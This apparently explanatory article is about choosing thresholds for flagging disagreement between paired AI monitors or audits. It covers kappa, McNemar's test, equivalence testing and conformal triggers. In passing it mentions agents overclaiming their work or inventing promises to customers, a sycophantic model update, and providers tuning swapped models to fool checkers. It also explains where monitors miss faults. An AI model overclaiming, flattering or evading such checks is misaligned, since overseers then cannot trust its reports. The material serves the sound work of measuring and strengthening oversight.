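# Thresholds for flagging divergence between paired monitors or audits of AI systems

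## What is compared, and why two monitors or audits differ

In AI safety, a monitor is a program, a model or a person that reviews what an AI system does and returns a verdict or a score. An audit is a bounded examination of such a system against stated criteria, ending in findings or measured results. Examples include a benchmark test by an outside laboratory and an inspection of a company's security practices. Monitors and audits both make mistakes, so people often repeat the work as a precaution. They put a second monitor on the same material, ask a second body to repeat the test, or run the computation again. The two results form a pair, and any measured difference between them is a divergence. A divergence is a disagreement if the verdicts conflict, as when one monitor flags a session that the other passes.

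Paired monitors or audits diverge frequently, often for mundane reasons, so whoever runs a pair needs a threshold, the amount of divergence that triggers a flag. No general standard seems to exist for setting it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI test results in a uniform way, flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric when they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, and uses 5% for every metric. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, sends a session to a human reviewer when several judging models "assign materially different outcomes". It is difficult to define "materially" without knowing why pairs differ.

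### Three kinds of pair

The most familiar pair is two monitors reading the same session, which is the record of one run by an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a browser. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 sessions that benchmark scoring scripts had marked as failures. Two language models from different vendors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read every session with the same written instructions and without seeing each other's answers. Each decided whether the agent had really failed, the script had marked a success as a failure, the task was broken, or there was too little evidence to tell. Their verdicts matched on 92.7% of sessions, which leaves about 11 disagreements. They agreed less often on why an agent had failed. Human reviewers received the 74 sessions with either kind of mismatch.

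A pair can also consist of two bodies evaluating the same model. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an openly released model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports a score of 89.9% from Singapore and 96.4% from the United States. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of that text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

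The remaining kind compares a provider's output with a re-run. Many companies rent out access to the same openly released model from their own servers, and the customer cannot see what is running there. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a host may serve a quantised copy (stored at lower numerical precision, which is cheaper), a smaller imitation, or another model, all under the original name. One check is to send the host a prompt, run the same prompt on a trusted copy, and compare the outputs.

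### Why the results differ

Some divergence is due to chance. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and in a long session one early difference can send an agent down another path. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 sessions on a benchmark of software repairs and found that a model's score moved by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Even with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points. Results on single tasks vary more. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by a network of government institutes in which two models attempted each of 79 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did so on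 39. Two single attempts at such a task can easily give different results even when nothing is wrong. Averages vary less. In *MLIRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about compilers, one judging model re-graded 900 stored answers, and each tested model's average score changed by at most 1.15 points on a scale of 100.

A difference in method or settings can have a larger effect. When *MLIRBench* gave the same stored answers to another judging model, scores rose by 1.21 to 6.67 points because the new judge was more lenient. The three institutes deliberately tried different prompts on a reading-comprehension test and got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The set of questions may also differ. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark because of infrastructure trouble. For monitors, verdicts depend heavily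 on the information each one receives. In Dong and colleagues' audit, removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's verdicts and 13 of the other's.

A monitor's verdicts can change when the software that serves its model is upgraded, though few people would record the upgrade as a change of method. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk and planted single faults in correct agent sessions, so that the right verdict on each of 400 sessions was known. One monitor read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. When he reran it two months later, with randomness off and a newer version of the serving software, it repeated only 289 of its 400 decisions. A monitor that used the same model but checked every step repeated 392.

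Two monitors or audits can also differ because one of them is faulty. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) had one model re-grade answers that another had already graded, and the two agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. Agreement was lowest on one task, where the original judge's raw outputs confused true-or-false answers with letter answers, an error that the scoring program corrected before it computed any score. Mohammadi's smallest monitor flagged 397 of the 400 sessions, including all 100 clean ones. His step-checking monitor flagged none of the clean sessions, so the two would have disagreed on all 100 because of the smallest monitor's errors. Scoring scripts can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues concluded that 16 of their 150 recorded failures were acceptable work.

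There is no sharp line between a fault and a difference of method. The institutes' GSM8K results differed because of parsing rules and length limits, which are settings. The institutes still described the repair as debugging, and they were right to, because nobody had meant to measure the length limit.

Two differing results can also both be right if the system changed between them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that it had become excessively agreeable, and reversed the update within four days. The model kept the same name throughout. To find out how common silent changes are, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and recorded a field in the reply that identifies the configuration behind it. Across 69,600 replies, each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, including dated versions that customers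 treat as frozen. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field means, so a new value does not prove that behaviour changed, but it weakens the assumption that one name means one system. The system that responds can also vary from prompt to prompt. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found that the service refused some test prompts or passed them to a less capable model. Audits become outdated for the same reason, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

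Misreporting is the cause of divergence that people worry about most and the hardest to establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. An auditor can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which they judge not yet feasible. Published numbers can also change without any dishonesty. Fortune (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's launch post for its GPT-6 Astra model and found that the score listed there for a competitor changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and a final version are normal. An outside tester checking that score would have measured a different divergence for each of the three versions.

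### Size is a poor guide to cause

The size of a gap between two monitors or audits is not enough to identify its cause. A gap of about six percentage points can arise by chance, based on Bjarnason and colleagues' figures, or from a more lenient judge, as in *MLIRBench*. At the Singapore institute, the answer-parsing and length problem produced a gap of about the same size.

Much larger gaps can be harmless. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and 99.9% on the same test with a different harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory and actions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the more generous harness used only documented features open to any developer. The 37-point gap therefore came from a difference in method that was openly visible. A small gap is not reassuring in itself,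 either. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider that changes its system and then tunes the new version to give the old answers on the prompts a checker is likely to use, so that the checker would measure almost no divergence.

More generally, the institutes point out that a second team that repeats a published test on a hosted model and gets a different result cannot tell from the result alone whether the first claim was wrong, the methods differed, or the model changed under the same name. The institutes worked out why their own results differed by reading code and transcripts.

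### The trigger as a test

A trigger level helps people decide whether a pair shows only ordinary variation or something is wrong, but it does not identify the cause of a divergence. Ordinary variation includes chance and any difference in method that the people running the pair know about and accept. A flag means that the divergence is too large to attribute comfortably to ordinary variation, and that somebody should investigate.

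This requires knowing how far the pair usually diverges, which can be estimated from a calibration set of comparisons known or assumed to be sound. Epoch AI does something similar when it compares developers' reported scores for their own models with scores from its own runs. Its runs have a standard error of about 2 to 3 points, and it applies a conventional statistical test at the 5% significance level. If that test looks for gaps in both directions, a developer's score must differ by roughly four to six points to be flagged. This threshold depends on the noise in the measurement, whereas the 5% threshold in *Evaluation Cards* is the same however noisy the benchmark is.

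How well a trigger works depends on three rates. The false alarm rate is the share of comparisons without a real problem that the trigger flags. The detection rate, or statistical power, is the share of comparisons with a real problem that it flags. The base rate is the share of all comparisons that have a real problem, and it does not depend on the trigger.

Lowering the trigger level cannot reduce either the false alarm rate or the detection rate, and in practice it raises both. Comparisons above the old level stay flagged, and those between the two levels, both sound and faulty, are now flagged too. The same trade-off appears when a single monitor votes several times. Mohammadi had one monitor read each session three times and flagged the session if at least two of the votes were to flag it. This caught 16% of sessions in which the agent had made the customer an invented promise. Requiring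 only one vote caught 36%, but raised false alarms on clean sessions from 1% to 2%. Clean sessions usually far outnumber faulty ones, so even this small increase matters. If 5% of sessions were faulty, the share of flags that pointed to a real fault would drop from 82% to 70%. He also chose the looser rule after seeing the votes, which tends to make its results look better than they are.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Mohammadi's reply-only monitor flagged between 34% and 76% of sessions with four types of fault that left no trace in the reply. It could not have detected those faults, and it flagged clean versions of the same sessions exactly as often. The size of the calibration set also matters. His step-checking monitor raised no false alarms in 100 clean sessions, which is still compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

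### An example with 10,000 sessions

The discussion from here on uses one example with invented numbers. Two monitors, A and B, read the same 10,000 agent sessions, and each monitor either flags or passes each session.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A flags** | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| **A passes** | 40 | 9,810 | 9,850 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitors disagree on 130 sessions, or 1.3%, and agree on the other 98.7%. Nearly all the agreement comes from sessions that neither monitor flagged. Of the 190 sessions that at least one of them flagged, they agree on 60, which is less than a third. The agreement rate therefore depends on whether the measure counts sessions that neither monitor flagged.

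Monitor A flags 50% more sessions than B. It may have stricter instructions, receive tool outputs that B does not, or have a fault that makes it flag some harmless pattern. Some of the 130 disagreements would probably disappear if both monitors were run again on the same sessions. A change in the agent cannot explain the difference if both monitors received the same stored records. The table does not show which sessions actually contain problems, so nobody can use it to calculate either monitor's false alarm rate or detection rate, or to tell how many of the 9,810 sessions that both passed contain a problem.

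## Measuring a difference and deciding how much to tolerate

The 1.3% disagreement between monitors A and B is hard to judge without a point of comparison. Two monitors that rarely flag anything will agree on nearly every session even if their flags are unrelated, so we can't tell from 98.7% agreement alone whether A and B tend to flag the same sessions.

### Agreement beyond chance

In 1960 the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, Cohen's kappa, that compares the observed agreement with what two unrelated monitors would reach if they flagged at the same rates. A flags 1.5% of sessions and B flags 1%. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag 0.015 × 0.01 = 0.015% of sessions and both would pass 0.985 × 0.99 = 97.515%, so they would agree on 97.53% by chance. Kappa is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most that is possible:

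κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.987 − 0.9753) / (1 − 0.9753) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is only 0.47 here, despite 98.7% agreement, because chance alone would produce 97.53% agreement. The pair achieved 1.17 of the remaining 2.47 percentage points, or about 47%. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme case. If two raters each use the same label 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

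Kappa is hard to interpret when flags are rare, because it depends on how common they are as well as on how often the monitors disagree. If A and B had each flagged about half the sessions and still disagreed on 1.3%, kappa would be 0.97. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* demonstrates this with yes-or-no ratings of 60 eyes, on which two examiners agreed 53 times. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 shared answers were "yes", and 0.77 when the data were rearranged so that 27 were "yes" and 26 were "no". A kappa that counts as good in one deployment may therefore be impossible to reach in another.

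Safety verdicts are often lopsided, with most answers getting the same label. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same AI-written answers in English and in five translations. On requests for advice in fields such as finance, one judge, Command-A, gave matching verdicts on safety 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows any number of raters, was 0.09. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such high overlap to the dominance of one label and do not count it as evidence of reliable judging. They also warn that this dominance can lower alpha even when verdicts usually match. Both points are fair, because a handful of minority verdicts is too few to tell how well a judge recognises such cases.

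Unequal flag rates cause more problems for kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares tables in which two raters agree on 60 cases out of 100. Kappa is 0.13 when the raters answer "yes" 70 and 60 times, but 0.26 when they answer "yes" 30 and 60 times, even though those rates differ more. Unequal rates also limit how high kappa can go. If A had flagged all 100 sessions that B flagged, plus 50 others, kappa would still be only 0.80.

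Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised, partly because it stays close to the raw agreement when one answer dominates. The AC1 index does the same. This is a drawback for monitors, because both indices barely distinguish A and B from a pair that never flags the same session. Both are 0.99 for A and B, and would still be about 0.97 if A flagged 150 sessions, B flagged 100 and none overlapped, while kappa would be slightly below zero. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on measuring agreement between annotators, cites a warning that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so replacing kappa with it changes what is measured.

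Reporting agreement on flags and agreement on passes separately is more informative, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested in 1990. A and B issued 250 flags between them, and 120 of those were on sessions that both flagged, so their agreement on flags is 48%. Their agreement on passes is 99.3%. When flags are rare, kappa is always close to the agreement on flags (here 0.47 against 0.48), so it is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen flag is on a session the other monitor also flagged.

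### Which monitor flags more

Neither the raw rate nor kappa shows the direction of the disagreements. McNemar's test does, using only the sessions on which the verdicts conflict. If A and B were equally inclined to flag, those sessions would split about evenly between them, as in 130 tosses of a coin. The test statistic measures the departure from an even split:

(90 − 40)² / (90 + 40) ≈ 19.2

If the underlying split were even, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and would reach 19.2 about once in 86,000 samples, so A really does flag more than B. The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, so it overstates the evidence if many are near-copies of the same task.

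The test also requires both monitors to have scored the same sessions. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, scored 2,250 dialogues with a strict matching rule and again with an AI judge. The strict rule failed 949 dialogues that the judge passed, and the judge failed 67 that the rule passed, which gives a statistic of 765.7. A test for two independent samples would not have accounted for each dialogue receiving both scores.

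McNemar's test cannot measure total disagreement. If A and B had each flagged 65 sessions that the other passed, the statistic would be zero even though they would disagree on 130 sessions.

### Comparing scores

Many monitors return a score instead of a verdict. Suppose A and B also rate how suspicious each session looks, from 0 to 100. Subtracting B's score from A's gives a difference for each session. The mean of these differences shows whether A scores higher on average, and their standard deviation shows how much the gap varies between sessions.

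In the 1980s, the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised limits of agreement, which lie 1.96 standard deviations of the differences on either side of the mean difference. If monitor A scores 4 points higher than monitor B on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 6, the limits are 4 ± 11.8, or roughly −8 to 16. About 95% of sessions will fall between them if the differences follow a bell curve. Whoever uses the scores can then decide whether a 16-point gap on one session would change what they do.

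These limits are much wider than the uncertainty about the mean. With 10,000 sessions, the mean difference of 4 points has a standard error of 0.06, but the limits for single sessions run from −8 to 16. Monitoring data also tend not to follow the bell curve that the limits assume. Most sessions are harmless and both monitors score them near zero, so the limits mainly describe harmless sessions. Bland and Altman recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two scores, which shows whether the gap widens as scores rise. If it does, high-scoring sessions need separate limits.

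A high correlation, which people often report instead, does not show that two monitors agree. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it equals 1 for any rising line, including when A always scores exactly 20 points above B or exactly twice as high. Correlation also depends on how varied the sessions are. Suppose each monitor's score is the session's true level plus an independent error, with errors large enough to give the differences their standard deviation of 6. The correlation would be about 0.96 if the true levels had a standard deviation of 20 and about 0.47 if they had a standard deviation of 4, although the typical gap between the monitors would be the same in both cases.

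In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) asked whether small models that a public agency could run on its own hardware could replace a leading model as a safety judge. They rejected rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, because a small judge can put cases in the right order while rating severe failures as minor. Instead, they counted how often a local judge gave a "low" or "pass" rating to a case that the leading model had rated "critical" or "high". The smallest judge did so for 44% of those cases and the two largest local judges for about 10%. When the leading model judged the cases again, it downgraded 4% of its own severe ratings.

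Other pairs need other measures, such as the distance between texts when comparing a model's output with a re-run, or a difference scaled to the metric when two audits use different tests.

### A monitor's disagreement with itself

The 4% in Gautam and colleagues' study matters because no second judge could reasonably have matched the leading model more closely than the leading model matched itself. The same limit applies to any pair, and for yes-or-no verdicts it has an exact form. Suppose A flags a given session with probability *p* each time it runs, and B flags it with probability *q*. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs of B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one run of each with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives:

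disagreement between A and B = average self-disagreement of A and B + (*p* − *q*)²

The squared term cannot be negative. So if the random variation in A's runs is unrelated to the variation in B's, the two monitors should disagree with each other, over many sessions, at least as often as the average rate at which each disagrees with itself. Suppose A changes its verdict on 0.8% of sessions when run on them again, and B on 0.6%. Noise alone would then produce about 70 of the 130 disagreements, and the other 60 come from a consistent difference between the monitors. Running each monitor twice on a sample of sessions is enough to estimate this floor, which is needed to judge whether 1.3% is a lot.

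The floor varies widely between AI judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models choose the better of two stored answers, ten times over, with model versions fixed and the temperature at zero. Many people expect these settings to make a judge repeat itself exactly. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of comparisons between two runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5.16%. By the formula above, which also works for verdicts that allow a tie, Gemini and Sonnet should be expected to disagree on at least about 5% of these items. The real floor may be higher, because Ayyagari did not prevent the service from returning saved replies, and any saved replies would have made the judges look more stable than they were.

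The instability is concentrated in close cases. On the items where Gemini's verdict varied between runs, two of its runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, deliberately chose close cases, asking two older OpenAI models to pick between pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, although the figure for the typical question was only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge. The study used the default temperature and randomized the order of the answers, so some of the variation reflects a preference for whichever answer came first. The 13.6% is not directly comparable with Ayyagari's figures, which count pairs of runs that differ. A judge that gives its minority verdict one time in ten scores 10% on Yagubyan's measure and 18% on Ayyagari's.

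Judges that read agent sessions can be more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to classify how honestly AI agents had reported the extent of their work, and collected eight verdicts on each of 774 runs. All eight matched in 91.1% of runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an explicit overclaim or merely misleading, which was the most important distinction in the study.

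Turning off a monitor's randomness makes its answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this with three openly released models that checked summaries for factual errors. With randomness on, the models' alphas across three runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. With it off, accuracy against human labels was slightly lower than that of an average single run with it on. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

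Low self-disagreement does not guarantee that a pair will agree, either, because it does not limit the squared term. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in retrained models, one judge gave identical scores in 94% of cases across three runs, but agreement between two different judges had an alpha of 0.627, just below a conventional minimum of 0.667. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared four safety judges and found that agreement ranged from 63.3% to 87.5% across pairs.

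Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found an even wider gap between two small judges and human annotators. The judges scored 300 answers three times each on a 100-point scale, and gave the same score each time for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, respectively. Their average scores were 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than those of nine annotators, who agreed closely with one another. The answers came from a very weak model and the judges are old, so the size of the error may not carry over to current monitors.

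### Significance and importance

McNemar's test showed that A flags more sessions than B, but not whether the difference matters. The statistic of 19.2 is a poor guide to that because it depends on the amount of data as well as on how much the monitors differ. With a tenth of the data and the same proportions, the one-sided flags would number 9 and 4 and the statistic would be 1.9, which is not significant. With ten times the data, it would be 192.

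The reverse mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of agreement. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, points out that a small enough evaluation will fail to detect any difference. To show that two monitors are close enough, evaluators must define "close enough" and then test for it.

Equivalence testing does this. The usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, starts from the assumption that the difference is too large and requires the data to overturn it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which uses the procedure to compare translation scores, describes this as shifting the burden of proof. For A and B it works as follows:

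1. Before looking at the data, fix a tolerance. Here it is 1 percentage point in either direction.
2. Estimate the difference in flag rates and its standard error. A flags 1.5% and B flags 1.0%, so the difference is 0.5 points. For paired verdicts the standard error is √(130 − 50²/10,000) / 10,000, or about 0.114 points.
3. Test whether the true difference could be as high as +1 point. The estimate is 4.4 standard errors below that.
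4. Test whether it could be as low as −1 point. The estimate is 13.2 standard errors above that.
5. Conclude that the rates are equivalent if both distances exceed 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to a 5% error rate for each test.

A shortcut that always gives the same answer is to compute a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies inside the tolerance. The level is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side. Here the interval is 0.5 ± 0.19, or about 0.31 to 0.69 points. It excludes zero and stays below 1 point, so the difference between A and B is statistically significant but small enough to tolerate.

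In practice, a difference can be distinguishable from zero and still fall within the tolerance. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of a small audio model with ratings of GPT-4o mini on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, just above zero and just within a tolerance of 0.25. Two comparisons of tutoring methods from *MisconceptDialogue* show other combinations.

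| Comparison | 90% interval | Tolerance | Excludes zero? | Inside the tolerance? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Monitors A and B | 0.31 to 0.69 | ±1 | Yes | Yes |
| Monitors A and B | 0.31 to 0.69 | ±0.6 | Yes | Not established |
| Monitors A and B | 0.31 to 0.69 | ±0.25 | Yes | No, it is outside |
| *MisconceptDialogue*, methods C4 and B1 | −3.6 to 4.7 | ±5 | No | Yes |
| *MisconceptDialogue*, methods C1 and B1 | −2.0 to 6.2 | ±5 | No | Not established |

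People most often misread the last row. The difference between the two methods is not significant, but a difference of 6 points is still plausible. The data therefore show neither that the methods differ nor that they are equivalent, and more data are needed to decide.

Singh calculates the number of items needed as (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*², where *d* is the share of items on which the two members of a pair disagree and *m* is the tolerance. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero, and Singh describes it as giving an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. However, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of succeeding, and the chance that both succeed, as equivalence requires, is only about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises that chance to 80% and increases the number of items needed by almost 40%. With that change, A and B would need about 1,100 sessions at 1.3% disagreement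 and a tolerance of 1 point. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number, and a true difference above zero would also increase it.

### Justifying a tolerance

No statistical procedure can supply the tolerance, and the tolerance chosen often decides the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language-model designs by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a tolerance of 0.02, and all ten were with 0.03. The paper also included a design meant to be clearly different. Its 90% interval ran from −0.041 to −0.025, so the design would have counted as equivalent under the loosest tolerance reported, 0.05.

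Some researchers base the tolerance on how much scores normally vary, and others on the size of the difference they need to detect. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* allowed 3 points on a scale of 100, because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than the usual discrepancy between human annotators. The audio study allowed 0.25 points, and noted that this was stricter than the 0.44 given by a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allowed 5 percentage points because the groups of models it had to distinguish were 30 to 48 points apart, and it repeated the test with 3 and 7. Many other researchers set no tolerance. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

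Reporting results at several tolerances is good practice because it shows readers how much the findings depend on the choice. The usual justifications for a particular tolerance are weaker for a safety monitor. A tolerance based on the spread of scores or on disagreement between annotators widens as the measurements get noisier, and it doesn't take into account the consequences of a monitor's errors.

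A better way to set a tolerance is to start from the consequences of an error. Suppose a team wants to save money by replacing A with B, and its reviewers spend ten minutes on each flag. A tolerance of 1 percentage point allows the number of flags to change by up to 100 per 10,000 sessions, or about 17 hours of work. If the team can handle 17 extra hours, a tolerance of 1 point is reasonable for staffing.

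The tolerance will be different if the team bases it on missed incidents. If B replaces A, nobody will review the 90 sessions that only A flagged. Suppose that in past reviews, one in ten such flags concerned a serious incident. The team would then miss about nine incidents that A would have caught. If it can accept missing at most two, it can tolerate no more than 20 sessions that A flags and B passes, which is 0.2% of the total, compared with the actual 0.9%. The 40 sessions that only B flagged may include incidents that A missed, which would offset some of the loss, but the team would have to review those sessions to find out.

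Differences in opposite directions also rarely have equally serious consequences. Extra flags waste time, whereas missed incidents can harm people, so the tolerance can be wider for extra flags than for missed incidents. If only a deterioration matters, one of the two one-sided tests is enough, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

### When totals hide single cases

B passed the equivalence test on flag rates but would fail the team's limit on missed incidents, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the totals. Only A flagged 90 of the sessions and only B flagged another 40, so their totals differ by 50. If B had also flagged 90 sessions that A did not, the totals would be equal.

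Singh shows that differences between two models' answers often cancel out in their overall accuracy. He compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems, averaging over five repetitions. Accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers were right only under one method and 8.5% only under the other. He also collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

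Verdict changes that cancel out do no harm if only the total matters. Ayyagari found that Gemini changed about one verdict in twenty between runs, but the set of top-ranked models stayed the same. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, redrawing the verdicts changed each headline rate by less than one percentage point. A ranking or a staffing plan can be based on such totals. But a monitor's verdict on a single session may determine whether anybody looks at it, and a correct flag on another session does not make up for a missed one.

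The objection therefore holds for monitors, which need more than one tolerance. The difference in flag rates, the flags that only A raises, and the flags that only B raises each need a limit, and severe cases need their own. Gautam and colleagues report the rate of critical failures alongside the average score because a high average can conceal them. None of the limits on disagreements over individual cases can be zero, because even a perfect substitute for A would disagree with it as often as A disagrees with itself across repeated runs.

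Severe cases also have the least data. Suppose the team has 20 sessions known to contain serious incidents, and B flags all of them. At 95% confidence, B's true miss rate on such sessions could still be as high as 14%. The team would need 59 such sessions, all flagged by B, to bring that upper limit below 5%.

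## Choosing the trigger level for a single comparison

A tolerance determines which differences are small enough to accept overall, but the team running monitors A and B must also decide which gaps in individual sessions to investigate. In the earlier example, A scored 4 points higher than B on average, and the gap had a standard deviation of 6 points. The team needs a trigger level to decide whether a gap of, say, 15 points in one session warrants review. It can base that level on the false alarm rate it will accept, how serious false alarms and missed problems are, or the number of cases its reviewers can handle.

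### Starting from a false alarm rate

The most direct method is to measure how far the pair diverges on sound comparisons and put the trigger near the top of that range. Limits of agreement do this on the assumption that the differences follow a bell curve. The conformal rule, from a branch of statistics called conformal prediction, makes no assumption about their shape:

1. Compute the divergence for each of the *n* sound comparisons in the calibration set.
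2. Sort these divergences from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate, α.
4. Set the trigger at the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest divergence, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Flag any new comparison with a larger divergence.

With 199 sound comparisons and a rate of 5%, the trigger is the 190th smallest divergence, because 200 × 0.95 = 190. The rule works because a new sound comparison from the same source is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning every ordering of the 200 divergences is equally likely. The new one is therefore equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, and 10 of those ranks lie above the trigger.

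Lower rates require larger calibration sets. For a rate of 0.1%, 999 sound comparisons are just enough, and the trigger is the largest divergence among them. With only 998, the formula calls for the 999th smallest value, which doesn't exist, so no finite trigger can guarantee the rate. The minimum number of comparisons for a rate α is 1/α − 1, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the same rule as a p-value, (1 + *c*)/(*n* + 1), where *c* is the number of calibration divergences at least as large as the new one. If 4 of 999 sound comparisons match or exceed the new gap, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a trigger set for 1% flags it. The paper also points out that the guaranteed false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, so the rate with the one set a team has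 may be higher. With 999 comparisons and a target of 0.1%, the true rate will exceed the target for about 37% of calibration sets.

A stricter version limits this risk. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies monitors that read a model's internal activations, and accepts a trigger only if its false alarm rate is below α with confidence 1 − δ. The calibration set must then contain at least log δ / log(1 − α) independent sound cases. For a 5% rate with 95% confidence this is 59 cases instead of 19, and for 0.1% it is 2,995 instead of 999. One of Gao's tests, on web-browsing agents, had only 23 such cases, too few even for a 10% rate, which needs 29. Gao therefore set no trigger and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

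Coarse scores also make a trigger hard to set. AI monitors often return only a few round numbers, so many sound comparisons can tie at the highest value, and a trigger must then flag all of them or none. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failing AI agents, used triggers meant for a 10% false alarm rate, but such ties left 25 of its 48 test runs with no alerts. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, instead allowed 1.9% of clean sessions to be blocked, above its 1% limit, because the only stricter trigger would have blocked nothing.

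Setting the false alarm rate does not guarantee a useful detection rate. One of Gao's monitors looked for agents that obeyed malicious instructions planted in their data. It scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. But at the trigger meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, because the highest-scoring safe attempts scored above every unsafe attempt in those cases.

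### How many flags point to a real problem

When real problems are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate can produce far more false flags than true ones. Suppose a pair makes 100,000 comparisons a day, 10 of them involve a real problem, and the trigger detects 90% of real problems. It flags 9 of the 10 problems and about 1,000 of the 99,990 comparisons without one. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 1,009 flags point to a real problem.

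| False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

For half the flags to be true, the number of false flags must fall to 9. This requires a false alarm rate of 9/99,990, which is about 0.009%, or one in 11,110 sound comparisons. By the conformal rule, the calibration set would need at least 11,109 sound comparisons. The table assumes a 90% detection rate throughout, which is optimistic because raising the trigger level usually lowers the detection rate.

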